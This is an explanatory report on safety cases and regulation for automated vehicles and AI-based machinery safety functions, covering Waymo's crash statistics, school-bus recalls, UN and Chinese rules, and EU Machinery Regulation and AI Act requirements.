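The argument is that the car will yield if it detects the pedestrian in time, decides to yield and can stop. If something blocks its view, it must slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see. With a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so its maker requires detection at 40 metres.

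| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt the maker must answer |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian at 40 metres | 30,000 recorded encounters, no misses | The recordings contain very few wheelchair users |
| It decides to yield | 30,000 simulated crossings, no failures | Simulated pedestrians never hesitate or turn back |
| It stops within 40 metres | 200 track stops on dry and wet roads, all within 40 metres | The test cars had new tyres |
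| It slows down when its view is blocked | 30,000 simulated approaches past parked vans, no failures | The car may not notice that glare has blinded a camera |

By the 3/*n* rule, each set of 30,000 cases supports a failure rate below one in 10,000. If the three kinds of failure add up, the total could be as high as three in 10,000. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. At that rate of failure, a taxi that meets pedestrians at crossings 50 times a day would fail to yield about five times a year. The evidence can't rule this out, though most of these failures would hurt nobody because pedestrians usually look before they step out.

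Laying out the argument this way lets a critic challenge a specific claim. For example, an auditor who finds no wheelchair users in the recordings can tell which claim is unsupported. The argument is also missing a claim that the car recognises the crossing itself. A car that mistakes the crossing for ordinary road might predict that the pedestrian will wait.

### How careful is a careful driver?

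The maker's claim also depends on how often a competent and careful driver would fail to yield, and there is no agreed figure. Such a driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. That comparison can include drunk and distracted drivers. If such drivers caused half of all deaths on a tenth of the miles, a system that matched the average would cause 1.8 times as many deaths per mile as the other drivers. The stricter benchmark is harder to measure because crash statistics rarely identify careful drivers.

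The forum is preparing guidance on this. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept and requires each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept. A manufacturer may use a reference driver, like the models in Regulation 157, or an approach based on behaviour, which presumably means comparing the system with a description of how a careful person drives. It may also combine the two, and the proposal does not favour any of these options.

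This flexibility is understandable, since neither official model closely matched real drivers in the study by Olleja and colleagues. But it lets a manufacturer choose a low benchmark. If drivers in a city yield at only 60% of crossings, the robotaxi easily beats them but may not match a driver who always yields.

The guidance will also be late. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about six weeks after the regulation should take effect. The drafting group will meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. The topics GlobalAutoRegs lists include the careful driver and "end-to-end systems", in which one network turns camera images directly into driving commands. The crossing argument would be hard to apply to such a network, because detecting a pedestrian and deciding to yield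 are not separate steps that engineers can test individually.

### China's more detailed rules

China voted for the global technical regulation but also has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules were based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

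For example, if the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop in its own lane. It must switch on the hazard lights, and the driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the car.

Inspectors can test each of these requirements on a track, and two inspectors would probably reach the same verdict. A car that stops in the wrong place fails, however good its documentation is. But detailed rules work best for behaviour that is easy to describe in advance, as in the cut-in test in Regulation 157. They can also prevent better designs, because a manufacturer that finds a safer response to an inattentive driver still has to use the prescribed one. China's approach suggests that a regulator can require specific behaviour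 where it knows what it wants and rely on broader evidence elsewhere.

### Objections to safety cases

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that BAE Systems, which had prepared the aircraft's safety case, had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct and had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. Haddon-Cave suggested calling safety cases "risk cases" instead.

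Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the format invites confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants analysts to assume that the system is dangerous and search for ways it could cause harm. The gap in the crossing argument is the kind of mistake she has in mind, because someone collecting evidence for the four listed parts has little reason to look for a fifth.

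The UN rules require outside audits, and defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can challenge the argument. Independent review helps only if the reviewers have enough time, access to the raw data and the power to refuse approval. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for approving the work without checking it properly.

Another remedy is to write down defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true. The last column of the crossing table lists four. The manufacturer has to answer each one or leave it visibly open, which makes weaknesses harder to hide, but this only works for doubts that someone has thought of.

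The most convincing reply is to attach a measured indicator to each claim, because real events can then prove the claim wrong. If 1,000 robotaxis each meet 50 pedestrians a day at crossings, a failure rate of three in 10,000 means about 15 failures a day. If the company finds 40 in one day, the safety case is almost certainly wrong. But failures are hard to find, because a car that never detected the pedestrian won't log a failure to yield. The company would have to find missed pedestrians another way, such as by having people review a random sample of recordings.

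### Approval after retraining

Suppose those recordings show that the robotaxi often fails to detect people under umbrellas. The company adds 5,000 images of umbrellas to its training data and retrains the network. The new version may detect umbrellas but miss some cyclists that the old one recognised.

A document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats each retrained network as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and submit for assessment again. It also rules out networks that keep learning on the road. Software updates fall under UN Regulation 156, which requires an audited procedure for managing them. Before each update, the manufacturer determines whether it affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests. An identification number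 for the approved software lets inspectors check which version a car is running.

A good safety case limits the retesting needed after an update, because it shows which evidence depends on the changed part. For the umbrella update, the company would have to repeat the detection tests and any simulations that use the detector, but the 200 braking tests would still count. With an end-to-end network, retraining could change every driving decision, so much less of the old evidence would still apply.

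The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers another route for medical devices that use AI. A 2022 law lets it approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and what risks the changes could bring. As long as the manufacturer follows the plan, it doesn't need a new application for each update. For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans could get permission to retrain it for new scanners, provided the software still detects at least 90% of strokes and gets no worse for any age group. Retraining the software to detect tumours would fall outside the plan.

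A similar plan would let the robotaxi company fix the umbrella problem sooner. But if the company tried many retrained versions on the same acceptance test, one could pass by luck, as in the runway example. Each update would therefore need fresh test data. A doctor can check a flagged scan before treating the patient, but a robotaxi acts on its network's output within a fraction of a second. For cars, advance approval would therefore be easiest to justify for narrow changes that the company first releases to a small part of the fleet.

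## Waymo: crash statistics, outside audit and failures of specific rules

In the United States, a company can put driverless taxis on the road without showing a safety case to any federal authority. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the country's leading robotaxi service and operates in 15 cities. It publishes crash statistics and its safety case method, and an outside firm has audited parts of its safety work. Its cars still repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children.

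### Who can stop a driverless car

Jaguar makes many of Waymo's taxis and itself certifies that their brakes, lights and airbags meet federal standards. No federal standard covers how an automated system should drive, so Waymo has nothing to certify about its driving. NHTSA mostly acts once cars are on the road, by investigating suspected safety defects and, if necessary, ordering a recall, which for Waymo usually means a software update.

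NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and California has required the same of companies testing there since 2014, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, so the federal data alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. The crash reports also leave out traffic violations that hurt nobody.

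States grant permission to operate, under what the Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned rules calls a "patchwork" of laws. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues deployment permits and can restrict them. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymos had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

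Each company currently decides for itself when its software is safe enough, but federal policy began to change in 2026. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the US Department of Transportation promises the first safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and a repeatable test for each, and scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle meets the requirements.

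### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo's method starts from one top-level claim, that its service poses no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the system's design, such as a sensor whose failure leaves the car without a view to one side. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as turning across a cyclist's path. Operational hazards arise while the service is running, such as when a car breaks down in a tunnel.

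Each layer has acceptance criteria, which Waymo checks with measured indicators and target values. For behavioural hazards, the criteria differ along five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, which road user causes the conflict, which driving ability is at issue, whether the system is working normally, and whether the criterion concerns single events or totals. The last dimension matters most for rare situations, which need their own criteria. A car can meet a limit on predicted injuries per million miles across all driving and still handle one unusual situation badly every time.

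The method also includes a check on the credibility of the argument and the evidence, partly in response to Nancy Leveson's criticism that safety cases favour good news. But Favarò and colleagues call their work a "methods paper, not a results paper". It describes the kinds of criteria Waymo uses, but outsiders can't use it to check whether a particular release met them.

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes a formal safety review that the software goes through before deployment. Waymo itself decides whether to deploy. A recall report it filed in 2025 names two of the internal bodies that handle problems after release: a Field Safety Committee, which can order an urgent software fix, and a Safety Board, which decides on recalls. In 2021 Waymo proposed that federal regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. UN Regulation 185 instead requires an authority to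 examine the safety case before granting approval.

### What TÜV SÜD audited

Waymo takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products. The standard lists many topics that a safety case has to address, but lets the developer choose the acceptable level of risk and the tests. Two companies could therefore both follow UL 4600 and release cars with very different crash rates.

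In 2025 the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme. According to Waymo, the auditors assessed it against a best-practice guide from AVSC, an industry consortium, and the international standard ISO 15026-2. That standard specifies what an assurance case must contain and how to structure it, but not how good the evidence has to be. Waymo does not name UL 4600 among the audit criteria. Over several months, the auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies.

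A second audit covered remote assistance, in which a car in a confusing situation sends a request for information to a person elsewhere. The auditors compared Waymo's training and practices with another AVSC guide and spent several days watching the operation. Waymo announced that it had met the standards in both audits. TÜV SÜD had earlier reviewed how Waymo works with police and firefighters.

Waymo says the first audit judged how the company manages its safety case. Suppose the safety case includes a claim that the car waits for a stopped school bus in at least 99.9% of encounters. This kind of audit checks that the claim has an owner, supporting evidence and a completed review. Testing whether the claim is true would require other work, such as sampling recordings of school buses or rerunning the simulations, and Waymo doesn't mention any in its account. The audit still has some value,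 because a company without an orderly process would struggle to notice that a claim had become false.

### The crash record over 220 million miles

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. Its June 2026 analysis covers 220.6 million miles without a human driver, through March 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each type of outcome, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

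| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals show that chance can't explain the reductions. They reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exact, which barely affects them because that rate comes from billions of miles. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone, inside or outside its car. Compared with human drivers, it reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 84% fewer that injured cyclists.

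The comparison's reliability depends on the human benchmark. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage estimates from the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then adjusts the benchmark to match where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and drive three quarters of their miles in the suburbs. They average three crashes per million miles. If Waymo splits its miles evenly between the two areas, the appropriate benchmark is four.

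For injuries, Waymo also corrects for crashes not reported to the police. It divides the police figure by 0.68, because a national estimate says 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%. The share of unreported crashes probably varies between cities, so the true reduction could be somewhat different, but no plausible correction removes the advantage. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag and serious-injury crashes.

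People crash more often late at night, but Waymo's comparison with human drivers can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages. The human figures also include drunk and tired drivers and old cars, so they describe current traffic, not the competent and careful driver of the UN rules. Waymo's figures don't depend on a driver in the car ready to take over, whereas Tesla's reflect the system and its driver together.

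Waymo's advantage also varies by crash type. Human drivers would have had about 206 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 11. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 48 and 28. For secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision, they were 25 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison, using crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes across the industry. Many were trivial, so the researchers kept only the 22% that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos.

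IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 95% interval for the first figure is roughly 59% to 75%. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

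Waymo's rate varied by city. It was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only begun limited service in 2024. IIHS cautions that the Austin sample was small. With a small sample, the true rate is uncertain. For example, if Waymo had five crashes over a distance in which human drivers would also have had five, its true rate could be anywhere from a third of the human rate to more than twice that rate. Waymo's later figures for Austin, covering 15.8 million miles, show 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

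The San Francisco figures are harder to reconcile. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years, include different crashes and use different human benchmarks. But the size of Waymo's advantage evidently depends on the choice of crashes and benchmark.

IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the current reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

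### Why the mileage says little about deaths

Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over 220.6 million miles, with a 9% chance of having none. Even with no deaths, that distance would be less than the 275 million miles they calculated were needed.

In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting in traffic, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count the death. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and each further death would raise it again. At the four million miles a week it reported in June, Waymo would reach that distance in spring 2027. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark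 for a city taxi.

The drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because the same kinds of crash cause both. But this assumes that a serious Waymo crash is no more likely to be fatal than a human driver's, and a rare fault could make that false. For example, a fleet whose cars occasionally enter closed freeway lanes at full speed might drive 200 million miles without hitting anyone, then kill several road workers in one crash.

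City-level results can also look more impressive than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it had none there. But human drivers would have averaged only 1.2 such crashes over the same miles, with a 30% chance of having none.

### The school bus failures

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a system driving about two million miles a week had very likely done this before.

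Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road when it should have kept waiting.

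Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. An NHTSA official asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service because it believed the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

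Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had counted 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, opened its own investigation that month.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these cases. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix addressed a different cause and would not have prevented this. TÜV SÜD had audited the remote assistance programme the year before, but an audit of training and procedures can't rule out individual wrong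 answers.

In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, a formal review of whether the fix worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was inadequate.

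Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging but not conclusive, because the period includes the summer holidays and police don't cite every violation. Waymo found the first violation it linked to the August release through its own monitoring, and that violation led to no citation.

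### Adding up miles from different software

Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault. Earlier versions drove those miles, so they provided no evidence of how the new version would behave around school buses. A change elsewhere in the software made the existing features for priority vehicles dangerous, so testers who examined only what the engineers had meant to change could have missed the fault.

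Each release is a new system in this sense, and the 220.6 million miles come from many releases. Pooling the miles assumes that the versions are similar enough for the old results to apply to the current one. If they are not, the pooled average can hide the difference for a long time. Suppose earlier versions had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles over 200 million miles, and a new one has twice that rate over 16 million. The pooled rate rises only to 0.75, still far below a human rate of 3.9.

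Looking at one release by itself solves this problem but leaves fewer miles to analyse. The August release was in wide use for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 63 injury crashes over that distance, so Waymo could notice if a release had lost most of its advantage over them. Serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo would expect 0.2 in 16 million miles at its own average rate and 0.4 if an update doubled that rate, a difference too small to detect in eight weeks of data.

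Some evidence supports pooling. Waymo's injury rates are well below the human benchmark in all five cities, and University of Michigan researcher Carol Flannagan, whom Waymo quotes, considers this consistency a strength. If updates often made the cars much worse at common tasks, some of these figures would probably show it. For rare situations, Waymo has to rely on tests it repeats for every release.

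### Evidence for a single rule

Crash statistics don't count a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars could do this at every stopped bus and the company could still report 82% fewer injury crashes, as long as no child stepped into a car's path. A car that always waited for buses could also be poor at avoiding cyclists. Compliance with the school bus rule therefore needs to be measured separately from crash rates, per encounter with a stopped bus.

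By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo would need 3,000 such encounters without a violation to claim that its cars fail at fewer than one bus in 1,000. The cars would have to be running the current software, and the encounters would have to resemble those in service, including buses that are approaching, on side streets or across several lanes. A failure rate can't be calculated from the 23 violations in Austin, because the district's count doesn't include the buses for which Waymos waited correctly.

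Human drivers break this rule too. In the January incident the NTSB described, five of them passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall. Comparison with human drivers is reasonable for crashes, where the aim is to reduce total injuries. It is less convincing for this rule, which is meant to let children assume that every car will wait, and Texas law makes no exception for drivers who break it less often than average.

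It also matters who counts the violations. Austin's evidence came from cameras on the buses. Waymo doesn't control those cameras, and they can record violations that a car's own logs would miss.

Waymo's freeway problems followed a similar pattern. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles that could drive past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). California found that incursions continued despite corrective measures. Days after the state banned its vehicles from freeways, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). These covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers,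 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's crash comparison uses benchmarks for surface streets, so it could not have given much warning of the freeway problem.

Stopping for school buses would be an obvious candidate for NHTSA's planned competency tests, but a test with one parked bus on an empty track might well have missed both known causes of Waymo's school-bus failures. In one, the software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus. In the other, a remote assistant in Michigan gave the car a wrong answer. A useful test would have to include other traffic, buses about to move off, and the remote assistants.

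## Industrial machinery in the EU: harmonised standards and notified bodies

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require an outside body to examine many systems that use neural networks to protect people from factory robots before those systems can be sold. European manufacturers of these systems will therefore have less freedom than Waymo, which decides for itself when its driving software is ready.

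A hypothetical robot arm stacks boxes on pallets and has no fence around it. Cameras monitor the floor, and a neural network stops the arm when someone comes within 2 metres. The manufacturer built the vision system itself and froze the network before sale. To sell the arm in the EU, the manufacturer has to apply a CE mark, declaring that the arm meets EU legal requirements.

### When the law requires an outside body

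Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions, and for the six categories in Part A, an outside assessor called a notified body must always take part. Four categories are conventional hardware, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth is separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. The sixth is machinery with such systems built in, "in respect only of those systems". A notified body would therefore examine the arm's vision system, and the manufacturer would assess the rest.

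The regulation puts a category with a serious inherent risk in Part A if, for example, no suitable standards exist or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both conditions apply to learned safety functions. The European Commission can later move a category to the less strict Part B, so the notified body partly makes up for a missing standard.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The arm's network no longer learns, so in everyday language it doesn't evolve. Intertek (2025), which sells testing services and would profit from a broader reading, argues that frozen networks are covered because the evolution takes place during training. The regulation's preamble gives this argument some support, because it justifies outside assessment partly by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, and freezing a network changes neither.

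If the undefined word is read narrowly, the built-in vision system seems to fall outside Annex I, and the manufacturer could assess it without a notified body. If a supplier sold the same system separately, it would belong in Part B, which includes devices that detect people. The supplier could avoid a notified body only by following standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

### From a legal requirement to a safety distance

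The law states essential requirements in general terms. For example, protective devices must ensure that people "cannot reach moving parts while the parts are moving". Harmonised standards supply the detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission then decides whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal. Once the Commission cites a standard, authorities must presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Manufacturers may use another method but have to show that it works, and authorities can still act against a compliant product that proves dangerous.

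ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices, shows what such detail can look like. Its 2010 edition assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. For a detection zone at floor level, the minimum distance from the danger, in metres, is

*S* = 1.6*T* + 1.2

where *T* is the time in seconds from detection to standstill and the 1.2 metres allow for an outstretched arm. If the cameras and network take 0.2 seconds and the robot needs another 0.3 to stop, *S* is 2.0 metres. An inspector can measure all of this.

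But the formula assumes that the device detects everyone who enters the zone. A tester can check this for a light curtain, which is a row of parallel light beams, by using a rod 30 millimetres thick. If the rod interrupts the beams everywhere, any thicker arm or leg will too. A network that recognises a dummy in grey overalls may still miss a worker hidden behind a large box. If the network detects the worker half a second late, the worker can be 0.4 metres from the arm before the arm stops.

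### What a notified body examines, and who pays

A notified body is usually a private company that a member state has judged competent and independent. No government authority approves the arm itself, as one would for a car under type approval. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. To protect the body's independence, the regulation bans consultancy work that could create a conflict of interest and forbids tying assessors' pay to the number of assessments they do or the results. The notified body still needs customers, as the boiler inspectors' agencies do. A manufacturer can't apply to several bodies at once, and a body that refuses a certificate has to tell the others, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one.

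The usual procedure is type examination. The notified body reads the technical file, which contains the risk assessment and test reports. For autonomous or sensor-driven machines, the file also describes, where appropriate, the data and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated the system. The body then examines a specimen of the arm. If the manufacturer followed a harmonised standard, the body checks that the manufacturer applied it correctly. Otherwise, the body must run or commission suitable tests of the manufacturer's own solution. The regulation doesn't specify how many tests are needed or how many people the network may fail to detect.

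A certificate lasts at most five years. The manufacturer needs an additional approval if it retrains the network in a way that may affect safety. The notified body's number appears beside the CE mark, but the body's evaluation report stays confidential unless the manufacturer agrees to release it.

A second procedure, full quality assurance, relies more on the manufacturer's organisation. The notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing. For a one-off machine, the body can instead verify the machine itself.

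Existing machinery standards suggest how much testing a learned function might need. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to reach performance level d of ISO 13849-1, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That limit was meant mainly for component failures. If a notified body also applied it to the network's mistakes, and people approached the arm ten times an hour, the network could miss at most one approach in 10 million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 30 million test approaches without a miss. A notified body can't stage that many, so it would have to accept a weaker claim, rely on simulation, or require a second sensor.

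### The AI Act's duties and the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of products that require third-party assessment. Five articles matter most for the robot arm:

| Article of the AI Act | Duty | Example for the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life; test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Decide before testing how many people the network may miss |
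| 10. Data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible | Include people who crouch or carry boxes |
| 15. Accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level and declare it in the instructions | State the detection rate, and test with dim light and dirty lenses |
| 17. Quality management | Document procedures for design, data, testing and incidents | Record who approved each training run |
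| 43. Conformity assessment | Check AI requirements within the assessment that the product law already requires | One procedure for the arm and its network |

The manufacturer originally had to meet these duties from August 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Other high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the dates mainly because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

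The Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct duties. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover the first four articles in the table, along with logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They leave out Article 43 because the Machinery Regulation has its own assessment procedures. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a note from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, says that manufacturers therefore won't, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says the change was presented at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

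From January 2027, a notified body may have to examine the arm, but for about 18 months no specific rule will require representative training data. The body could still refuse a certificate under the general rule that errors in a control system's logic must not create hazardous situations.

### The state of the standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to speed up the committee's work and aim for the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

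So far, the Commission has cited one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported that the committee had finalised a draft of the risk management standard in December 2025, but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists it among 35 standards under development. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those cited under the AI Act.

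International work on AI in safety functions is also at an early stage. IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, describes ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, as the first basis for developing and controlling such functions. The report distinguishes between AI that existing safety methods can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it offers guidance but contains no requirements to certify against. ISO and IEC have begun a follow-up, TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements. The draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery risk assessment, also draws on an earlier ISO report on machine learning in machinery.

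### Few requirements set a threshold

Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act contain most of the technical duties. By a rough count, three of the eight set requirements for the system itself, which must keep logs, allow human oversight, and be accurate and robust. The other five mainly concern procedures, data and documents, and none of the eight sets a minimum level of performance.

The Machinery Regulation has three special requirements for self-evolving control systems. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, allow correction at all times, and record data on their safety decisions. The only numerical requirement is that manufacturers keep those data for one year. For lifting equipment, the same regulation sets numerical safety factors. A wire rope sling should generally hold five times its working load and a chain sling four times, and these factors double for equipment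 that lifts people.

EN 18286 is designed as a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a sector-neutral standard for an organisation's quality management system. An auditor could use it to check that the robot's manufacturer measured the detection rate and that a manager approved the result, but the approved rate could still be far too low.

The lack of a numerical threshold in EN 18286 is defensible, because no single number would suit both a robot arm and recruitment software. This argument is weaker for a future machinery standard on detecting people, which could prescribe postures, clothing and lighting, and set a maximum number of misses for each. Manufacturers might then train their networks for the listed cases, so the notified body would also need test cases that the manufacturers had not seen.

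### Who writes the standards, and who can assess the product

National standards bodies send experts to JTC 21 and vote on its drafts. Many of the experts work for companies with an interest in the outcome. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the process after a complaint. The Commission had told the complainant that the committee's minutes "cannot be shared broadly with the general public", citing data protection and copyright. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, by the EESC, an EU advisory committee, calls for more participation by small firms, unions and civil society, and for funding to make it possible.

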